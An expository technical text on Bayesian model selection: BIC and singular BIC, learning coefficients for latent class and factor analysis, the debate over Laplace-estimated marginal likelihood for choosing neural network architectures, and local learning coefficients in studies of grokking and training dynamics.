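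Another option is to estimate the coefficients by simulation, as Imai does. In samples of 10 to 50 observations from two binomials, sBIC with estimated coefficients did about as well as sBIC with the tighter bound, and WBIC did poorly in the smaller samples. This does not prove that the estimated coefficients were accurate. For three components fitted to data from one, Imai's estimate is 1.29, although the true coefficient cannot exceed 1. In a dataset recording how often observers saw each of 128 cormorants, BIC and WBIC selected two groups of birds, while sBIC with estimated coefficients selected three, the third containing only 5.5% of the birds. The true number of groups is unknown.

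Bounds need more care when each component has many parameters. In latent class analysis, each person belongs to an unobserved class, and each class has its own probability of a "yes" to each of $r$ questions. With a Dirichlet prior with parameter $\eta$ on the class sizes, one bound adds $\frac\eta2\log n$ to the penalty for each surplus class. Setting $\eta=r+1$ gives the BIC penalty. Drton and Plummer drew 100 samples in each of several designs and allowed up to six classes. The table shows how often each criterion selected the true number of classes.

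| Design | Observations | BIC | sBIC, $\eta=r/2$ | sBIC, $\eta=r/2-1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 questions, 4 equal classes | 50 | 3% | 85% | 61% |
| 8 questions, 4 equal classes | 100 | 53% | 96% | 62% |
| 8 questions, 4 unequal classes | 500 | 47% | 98% | 82% |
| 10 questions, 4 unequal classes | 300 | 48% | 99% | 85% |
| 15 questions, 3 equal classes | 50 | 100% | 82% | 51% |

BIC selected the correct number of classes every time in the last design because models with fewer than three classes fit so badly that they were not selected even under BIC's large penalty. A smaller penalty in that design only made it possible to select too many classes.

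With $\eta=1$, the value for a uniform prior on the class sizes, sBIC chose six classes in nearly every sample from the four-class designs, probably because it uses the maximized likelihood. With eight questions, a surplus class adds nine parameters, which can easily raise the maximized log-likelihood, by fitting noise, by more than the $\frac12\log100=2.3$ nats that sBIC adds to the penalty. The exact evidence averages the likelihood, so it might not favor surplus classes in the same way. Drton and Plummer recommend $\eta=r/2$ or slightly more for finding the number of classes, even if an analyst would not otherwise choose that prior.

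### Learning coefficients in factor analysis

In a factor analysis of $p$ observed variables with $k$ factors, the covariance matrix of the variables is

$$\Sigma=BB^\top+\Psi,$$

where $B$ is a $p$ by $k$ matrix of loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each variable, and $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. Until the number of parameters exceeds the number of free entries in $\Sigma$, the model has dimension $d_k=p(k+1)-\frac{k(k-1)}2$.

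Drton and Plummer had already applied sBIC to this model with coefficients from work in progress. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, published the proof. If the data come from a typical model with $r\le k$ factors, and the prior density is smooth and positive everywhere, then the $k$-factor model has multiplicity 1 and

$$\lambda_{kr}=\frac{p(k+2)+r(p-k+1)}4=\frac{d_r}2+\frac{(p-r)(k-r)}4.$$

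In the second form, the first term is the ordinary penalty for the $r$ real factors, and each surplus factor adds $(p-r)/4$.

The case with no real factors shows where the quarter comes from. The noise variances can match the diagonal of $\Sigma$ whatever the loadings are, so only the off-diagonal entries constrain the loadings. Each of those entries is a sum of products of two loadings, which makes the excess loss fourth-order in the loadings. It stays below $\varepsilon$ if each loading is at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With $pk$ loadings and $p$ noise variances, the prior mass is of order $\varepsilon^{pk/4+p/2}$, which gives the formula with $r=0$.

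Adding one surplus factor raises $d_k/2$ by $(p-r)/2$, so BIC's penalty for it is twice the leading term in the evidence. Drton and Plummer analyzed 143 observations of changes in six currencies' exchange rates against the pound. If there are two real factors, a third adds $\log143=5.0$ nats to the leading penalty in the evidence, but 9.9 to BIC's penalty. Hedibert Lopes and Mike West had earlier sampled from the posterior and found a probability of 0.88 for the two-factor model under one prior and 0.98 under another, with nearly all the rest on three factors. BIC gave two factors a higher probability than either of these, and sBIC was closer to the sampled results. Drton and Plummer found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on random subsets of 25 to 100 observations, where sBIC's log Bayes factors were close to the sampled ones.

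The theorem covers only typical covariance matrices, and special ones can have smaller coefficients. For the one-factor model, the coefficient is $p$ if the factor affects at least three variables, $p-\frac12$ if it affects exactly two, and $\frac34p$ if it affects one or none. Drton and colleagues show that the theorem's formula applies when a larger model is fitted to one-factor data, as long as every pair of variables is correlated. They do not identify the exceptions for data with two or more real factors. This gap matters in practice because many pairs of questions in a questionnaire are uncorrelated when each question reflects only one of several independent factors.

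The formula also fails when the number of factors is close to the number of variables, although the main theorem doesn't exclude this case. For three variables, two fitted factors and one true factor, the formula gives a coefficient of 3.5. But a 3 by 3 covariance matrix has only six free entries, so the coefficient cannot exceed 6/2 = 3, which is the value the paper gives in a separate result for this case.

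### Why BIC can still find the number of factors

BIC penalizes a surplus factor twice as much as the marginal likelihood does. Even so, *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (Nguyen and Hirose, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, BIC selects the right number of factors at every sample size beyond some point. The proof assumes a fixed number of variables, a finite list of candidate models with bounded parameters, and independent observations with finite fourth moments, but it does not require normal data.

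Their proof works with covariance matrices instead of loadings. A model with too few factors loses log likelihood in proportion to $n$, which no penalty of order $\log n$ can offset. A model with too many factors can gain only by fitting noise. If its covariance matrix is at a small distance $\delta$ from the true one, its total log likelihood exceeds that of the truth by at most

$$-cn\delta^2+A\sqrt{n\log\log n}\,\delta\;\le\;\frac{A^2}{4c}\log\log n$$

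for some positive $c$ and $A$ that do not depend on $n$. The first term is the real loss of fit and the second is the most that noise can add. BIC's extra penalty grows like $\log n$, so it eventually exceeds any such gain.

The non-identified loadings do not affect the proof, because BIC uses only the best fit a model can achieve. That fit is the same whether one loading matrix or a thousand produce the best-fitting covariance matrix, so the proof does not need the learning coefficient. Any approximation to the evidence does need it, because the evidence averages over the loadings and therefore depends on how much prior probability lies on those that fit well.

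Many other penalties are also consistent. Nguyen and Hirose show that the proof covers any penalty whose increase for surplus factors grows faster than $\log\log n$, as long as the penalty itself grows more slowly than $n$. Half of BIC's penalty and ten times BIC's penalty both qualify. A consistent penalty can therefore be the wrong size for approximating the evidence. With six variables, two real factors and 1,000 observations, the leading terms favor two factors over three by 1,000 to 1 in the evidence and by 1,000,000 to 1 under BIC. Both select two factors, but only the first ratio grows at the right order for a Bayes factor. BIC's error matters if the analyst reports these odds or uses them to average models, and in smaller samples it can change the selection, as it did in the rank simulation.

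None of these simulations included cross-validation, but the theory suggests that LOO would keep adding a surplus factor in some fraction of samples, however large the samples are, as it does with any unnecessary parameter. A surplus factor raises the expected total predictive loss by about $(p-r)/4$, which is one nat in the example with six variables. Nguyen and Hirose's proof excludes AIC because its penalty does not grow with the sample size, though they do not prove that AIC selects too many factors.

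### The number of factors when no model is true

Real correlations rarely come from only a few factors, so Nguyen and Hirose define a pseudo-true number of factors. This is the smallest number of factors for which the model's best covariance matrix is as close to the true one, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, as that of any other candidate. If some candidate contains the true covariance matrix, the pseudo-true number is the usual true number.

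Their theorem then also requires that the best candidates share the same best covariance matrices and that the expected fit decrease at least quadratically with distance from them. Nguyen and Hirose illustrate a failure of the first condition with a single variable of variance 1 and two candidates with fixed variances, one too small and one too large, that fit equally well on average. Variances of 0.5 and 2.46 are one such pair. With 1,000 normal observations, the difference in their log likelihoods has a standard deviation of about 36 nats, while BIC's penalty for one extra parameter is 3.5. The choice then depends on chance, as it did between the normal distributions with means of −0.1 and 0.1. The same could happen in factor analysis if two candidates fix different loadings at zero and are wrong in different ways.

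A more common difficulty is that every added factor improves the fit slightly. The pseudo-true number of factors is then the largest the analyst considers, and BIC will eventually select it, sooner if the minor factors are stronger. Suppose that, with six variables and two major factors, a third factor improves the expected fit by 0.002 nats per observation, about the fit lost by ignoring a correlation of 0.06 between two variables. To leading order, including the third factor starts to improve predictions somewhere between 500 and 1,000 observations, and LOO would tend to select three factors from then on. sBIC would do so from about 4,600 observations and BIC from about 9,100.

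## The dispute over marginal likelihood in neural networks

Mathematicians have derived exact learning coefficients for factor analysis and reduced-rank regression, but not for most neural networks, and nobody can compute the marginal likelihood of a large network exactly. Researchers who select networks by marginal likelihood have mostly used the Laplace approximation, even though networks are singular. When this method selects a bad network, it is therefore hard to tell whether marginal likelihood is a poor criterion or the approximation is inaccurate.

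### From MacKay to Immer

The designer of a neural network has to choose its size and how strongly to shrink its weights toward zero. The usual method is to hold back some data and choose the settings that predict them best. In 1992 David MacKay proposed maximizing a Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood instead, which leaves all the data for training. The estimate also has a gradient, so the designer can adjust many settings at once without trying every combination.

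Give each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and precision $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ shrinks the weights more, an effect practitioners call weight decay. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, and let $h_j$ be the curvatures of the total loss $nL_n$ at $\hat\theta$, one for each principal direction. The estimate is then

$$\log p(X^n)\approx-nL_n(\hat\theta)-\frac\tau2\|\hat\theta\|^2-\frac12\sum_j\log\left(1+\frac{h_j}\tau\right).$$

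If we hold the curvatures fixed, the best value of $\tau$ satisfies

$$\tau\|\hat\theta\|^2=\sum_j\frac{h_j}{h_j+\tau}.$$

Each direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if the data determine it much better than the prior does, and nearly 0 if the prior dominates. In MacKay's framework, the sum is the effective number of parameters, which can be far smaller than the number of weights.

The matrix of curvatures for a million weights has a trillion entries, so large networks need an approximation that takes less computation. Immer and colleagues used one in 2021 to choose architectures (the arrangement of a network's layers) and to tune prior precisions during training. Lotfi and colleagues quote them as saying that "we only need to choose the model with a higher LML value", where LML is the log marginal likelihood.

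A theorem that Germain and colleagues proved in 2016 gives this position some support. If the loss on any observation lies between 0 and $b$ nats, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[L(\theta)]\le\frac{b}{1-e^{-b}}\left[1-\left(\delta e^{-F_n}\right)^{1/n}\right].$$

The left-hand side is the expected loss of one set of weights drawn at random from the posterior, so a low free energy guarantees a low loss, but the guarantee is weak. For 50,000 images in ten classes, with losses of at most 4 nats, the limit falls below the 2.30 nats of uniform guessing only if the free energy is below 0.83 nats per image. Two networks with the same actual loss can also have very different limits.

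The theorem applies to a model and prior fixed before seeing the data. Choosing among 25 architectures weakens the guarantee only slightly, as if the free energy were $\log 25 = 3.2$ nats higher. Tuning a continuous precision searches over infinitely many priors, and Lotfi and colleagues point out that this removes the guarantee altogether.

### Twenty-five networks

In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues repeated Immer's set-up with 25 image classifiers. Some were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. These had up to five blocks, with between 2 and 32 channels in the first block. The others were residual networks (ResNets), which also pass each block's input directly to its output. These had between 8 and 101 layers. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

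For each network, they estimated the marginal likelihood with a Laplace approximation and measured the test accuracy of predictions averaged over 20 draws from the approximate posterior. They then computed the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other.

With a prior precision of 100, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As the precision fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the accuracies barely changed. At the lowest precision, an analyst who followed Immer's rule would have tended to choose one of the worse networks. The conditional marginal likelihood, computed on the last 20% of the training data, correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low precisions.

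Marginal likelihood rewards good probabilities as well as correct labels, so accuracy is an imperfect test of it. The largest convolutional networks were accurate but overconfident, so their log scores were poor. Testing against accuracy does not explain the reversal, however, because test log likelihood gave a similar pattern on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 there was almost no correlation at high precisions and a negative one at low precisions.

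Immer and colleagues, however, tuned the precision during training by maximizing the estimated marginal likelihood, rather than fixing it in advance. When Lotfi and colleagues did the same, the procedure selected high precisions, and the estimated marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy overall. The correlation was stronger when each layer had its own precision. With a single precision for the whole network, it was still negative among the convolutional networks.

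A positive correlation over both families can hide a failure like this. Suppose three ResNets rank in the top three in the same order on both measures, while three convolutional networks rank in the bottom three in opposite orders. The rank correlation is 0.77 across all six networks but −1 among the convolutional networks, so an analyst choosing between any two of those would always choose the wrong one.

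### How much of the reversal is approximation error

The Laplace formula shows why the ranking changes. Lowering $\tau$ from 100 to 0.001 increases the penalty for each direction that the data determine well by $\frac12\log100{,}000$, or 5.8 nats. On 50,000 images, a network that fits better by 0.1 nats per image gains 5,000 nats, and the increased penalty on about 870 additional well-determined directions would cancel this gain. A weakly determined direction with a curvature of 0.01 adds almost no penalty at $\tau=100$ but 1.2 nats at $\tau=0.001$. Large networks have more directions of both kinds, so they drop in the ranking, while their predictions hardly change because the data outweigh the prior.

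In asymptotic theory, the width of the prior affects only terms that do not grow with $n$. Here that effect is larger than BIC's penalty of $\frac12\log50{,}000=5.4$ nats per parameter.

Part of the reversal comes from the marginal likelihood itself. In the straight-line simulation, where the approximation played no role, multiplying the prior variance of one slope by 10,000 lowered the log marginal likelihood by 4.5 nats. The product model, with mean $ab$, is in effect a two-layer network with one weight per layer, and it shows how a singular model can behave. The table gives the penalties in nats for 1,000 observations with a sample mean of 0.5 and normal priors of precision $\tau$ on both $a$ and $b$. Both estimates use the Gauss–Newton form of the Hessian, which is common in neural networks, and count only one of the two equal peaks.

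| Prior precision | Exact | Laplace, full matrix | Laplace, layers separate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 6.71 |
| 0.1 | 4.85 | 4.66 | 8.57 |
| 0.001 | 8.54 | 6.91 | 13.12 |

As the prior precision falls from 1 to 0.001, the exact penalty rises by 4.8 nats, but the full Laplace penalty rises by only 3.0. Widening both priors spreads out the product $ab$ much faster than either weight, and the Laplace approximation captures only part of this effect. So a better approximation would not necessarily make the marginal likelihood less sensitive to the prior.

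The last column shows an error in the other direction. Lotfi and colleagues used a Kronecker-factored Hessian, which treats the layers as independent. In the product model, this ignores that a change in $a$ can compensate for a change in $b$, so the estimate treats a redundant direction as well-determined. The estimated penalty then rises by 6.4 nats, when it should rise by only 4.8. A wider network has more redundant directions between its layers, so this error probably also contributed to the negative correlations.

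The estimate can also depend on where training stops. The weights $a=7.07$ and $b=0.0707$ give the same mean of 0.5 as two equal weights, but at a precision of 0.001 the full Laplace estimate of the log marginal likelihood is 2.0 nats lower for the unequal pair. In ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, every hidden unit can be rescaled in this way. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) proposes an estimate that does not change under such rescaling.

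The experiment is therefore good evidence against choosing architectures by Laplace estimates with an arbitrary fixed prior, but it does not establish how the exact marginal likelihood would rank the 25 networks. Lotfi and colleagues reply that almost all their other experiments, including the Fourier regression, used exact values and gave qualitatively similar results. Those results support their general claim that the marginal likelihood can be higher for models that predict worse, but they provide little evidence about these particular networks.

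### Replies and later use

MacKay had already seen a weak correlation between marginal likelihood and predictive performance in networks with a single prior precision, and a stronger one when each layer had its own precision. He treated a weak correlation as a sign of badly chosen priors, and advised looking for models with a higher marginal likelihood. On this view, the failure among the convolutional networks is a reason to improve the prior rather than abandon marginal likelihood.

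Lotfi and colleagues agree that a mismatch can reveal a bad prior, but object that nobody knows in advance how many precisions to tune. They also showed that a wide search can overfit, using a Gaussian process (a prior distribution over curves) whose average curve was the output of a small neural network. When they trained that network by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the average curve followed the training points closely, but the predictions elsewhere were poor and overconfident. The complexity penalty did not prevent this because it does not depend on the average curve.

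Kirsch also distinguishes scoring observations jointly from scoring them one at a time. In an example from Lotfi and colleagues, one posterior draw assigns probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to the correct labels of two images, and a second draw assigns 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging over the draws gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the product of the separate predictions is 0.25. The joint probability is only 0.09, because each draw gives the pair of labels a probability of 0.1 × 0.9.

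The marginal likelihood and its conditional version use the joint probability of several observations, while an ordinary validation loss scores each observation separately. Kirsch notes that the two kinds of score converge per observation as data accumulate, but that a sample too small for them to converge "can still be a lot". In the 25-network experiment, the validation loss of the averaged predictions also gave a ranking that agreed with test accuracy. An analyst with enough data to hold some back may therefore not need a marginal likelihood.

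Researchers have continued to use Laplace estimates. *laplax* (2025) presents a software library for computing them and recommends the log marginal likelihood as an important tool for model selection. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) uses a Laplace estimate to set the strength of regularization in networks that approximate physics functions. An inner loop fits the weights and an outer loop scores the regularization strengths, so users don't have to choose them by trial and error.

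*Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) applies the estimate to the harder task of choosing an architecture. To avoid computing the Hessian, it uses the variances from a variational approximation that treats all weights as independent. For a Gaussian posterior, those variances are the reciprocals of the Hessian's diagonal entries. In the product model, this gives the last column of the table, where the penalty is 3.0 to 4.6 nats too high for only two weights.

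### The local learning coefficient

Other researchers have tried to measure the singular geometry around the trained weights directly. The local learning coefficient $\lambda(\theta^*)$ is defined like the ordinary one, but counts only the prior mass in a small neighbourhood of a local minimum $\theta^*$. In the earlier example with two regions in one posterior, each region's $\lambda_W$ was a local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the local coefficient as the number of bits needed to specify a parameter whose excess loss is half as large.

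The usual estimator adapts WBIC. Starting from the trained weights $\theta^*$, it samples from a distribution proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right),$$

where the second term keeps the sampler near $\theta^*$. In large networks, the sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient computed on small batches of data and adds random noise at each step. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

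$$\hat\lambda(\theta^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(\theta)]-L_n(\theta^*)\right).$$

Linear networks, which multiply weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them, are a natural test because mathematicians know their exact coefficients at any depth. Watanabe's 8 by 8 matrix factorization is a linear network with two layers, and his WBIC results allow a rough check. At $\beta=1/\log n$, the average loss was about 76 nats above the minimum at rank 2 and 129 nats at rank 6. Dividing by $\log200=5.3$ gives estimates of 14.4 and 24.3, close to the exact coefficients of 14 and 24.

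This result is encouraging, but the model had at most 96 weights and the sampler could explore the whole posterior. The estimate also depends on the starting point. If $\theta^*$ were the true parameter instead of the best-fitting one, the rank-6 estimate would be only 18.5. Stopping training before it reaches the minimum would also make the estimate too low.

When the multiplicity is above 1, estimates of the learning coefficient can be wrong even with perfect sampling. For the product model with a true mean of 0, the WBIC penalties given earlier imply estimates of 0.27 at 100 observations, 0.34 at 1,000 and 0.42 at a million, while the true coefficient is 0.5.

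The choice of $\gamma$ matters as well. For a minimum that is quadratic in each direction, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda\approx\frac12\sum_j\frac{\beta h_j}{\beta h_j+\gamma},$$

which is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, with $\gamma$ in place of the prior precision and the curvatures multiplied by $\beta$. Take the product model with a mean of 0.5, 1,000 observations and $\gamma=100$. The estimate is about 0.30 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and 0.49 when $a=7.07$ and $b=0.0707$, although the exact coefficient is 0.5 at both points. The coefficient itself does not depend on how the weights are scaled, an advantage over flatness measures based on the Hessian, but the estimate does.

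Exact values are also available for some small nonlinear networks. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, study networks with $d$ inputs, $p$ outputs and $K$ hidden units that square their input. At a typical solution that uses every hidden unit,

$$\lambda=\frac12\min\left(K(d+p-1),\ \frac{p\,d(d+1)}2\right).$$

Each hidden unit has $d+p$ weights, one of which is redundant because of rescaling. The second term is the number of parameters needed to describe any set of $p$ quadratic functions. With 10 inputs and 5 outputs, a network with 10 hidden units has $\lambda=70$, close to half its 150 weights. With 100 hidden units, half the number of weights is 750, but $\lambda$ is only 137.5.

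Cullen and colleagues suggest replacing $K$ with the number of distinct active units when a solution uses fewer than all of them. This probably gives too low a value, because surplus units usually increase the coefficient, as surplus rank does in the matrix factorization.

They use the coefficient to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new cases well only after much more training. Their networks learn to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by a prime. Solutions that memorize the training examples have a higher coefficient than those that generalize. Estimates computed from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalization.

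Wang and Murfet use local coefficients to influence which solution a network finds. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

Wang and Murfet estimated how much each algorithm's local coefficient would change if a given training example had more weight. This requires only the covariance, across sampled network parameters, between the loss on that example and the overall loss. The most useful examples were strings whose brackets were almost nested or almost equal in number. Retraining on suitably modified data changed the proportion of networks that used each algorithm.

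None of this determines which architecture to choose. An analyst could combine the estimate with the training loss as $nL_n(\theta^*)+\hat\lambda\log n$, but this sum omits the width of the prior. If the trained weights stayed the same, the sum would rank the 25 image classifiers identically at prior precisions of 100 and 0.001, however much the exact marginal likelihood changed.

### Does the theory describe trained networks?

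Singular learning theory describes Bayesian posteriors in large samples, while engineers train networks by gradient descent on a fixed dataset. Both differences could matter.

The asymptotic formulas hold only when $\lambda/n$, the expected excess loss per observation, is small. For a network with $\lambda=5{,}000$ and 50,000 training images, the predicted excess would be 0.1 nats per image, which is plausible. With $\lambda=50{,}000$ it would be 1 nat, and the omitted terms could be just as large. Lotfi and colleagues ranked six standard architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that the Laplace estimate correlated positively with test log likelihood for small training sets but negatively for larger ones. They concluded that these networks are "nowhere near" the sample sizes at which the marginal likelihood would reliably find the best model.

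Gradient descent also changes the weights over time, whereas the posterior for a fixed dataset stays the same. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat grokking as two separate problems. The local coefficient indicates which of two well-fitting regions has more posterior probability, but the learning dynamics determine when, if ever, training reaches that region.

Some evidence supports a connection between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Mandt and colleagues that gradient descent with a constant step size and noisy gradients often behaves approximately like sampling from a tempered posterior. Wang and Murfet cite further theoretical and experimental support but call the correspondence a hypothesis rather than a theorem. They tested it in their bracket experiment by using posterior calculations to choose changes to the data, and gradient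 descent responded in the predicted direction.

The size of the response is harder to reconcile with the theory. If two solutions fit equally well and their coefficients differ by 2, the posterior at 10,000 observations favors the simpler one by about 100 million to 1. Almost all training runs that sampled from this posterior would end at that solution, but Wang and Murfet report a change in the proportion of runs that reach each one. Unless the two coefficients were almost equal, gradient descent must have favored the simpler solution much less strongly than the posterior does.

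Choosing networks by held-out loss does not require this hypothesis, because held-out loss measures the trained network's performance directly, whatever procedure produced its weights. The marginal likelihood scores the predictions of exact Bayesian updating, starting from the prior. If gradient descent finds solutions that sampling from the posterior would rarely produce, even an exact marginal likelihood could be a poor predictor of the trained network's performance.
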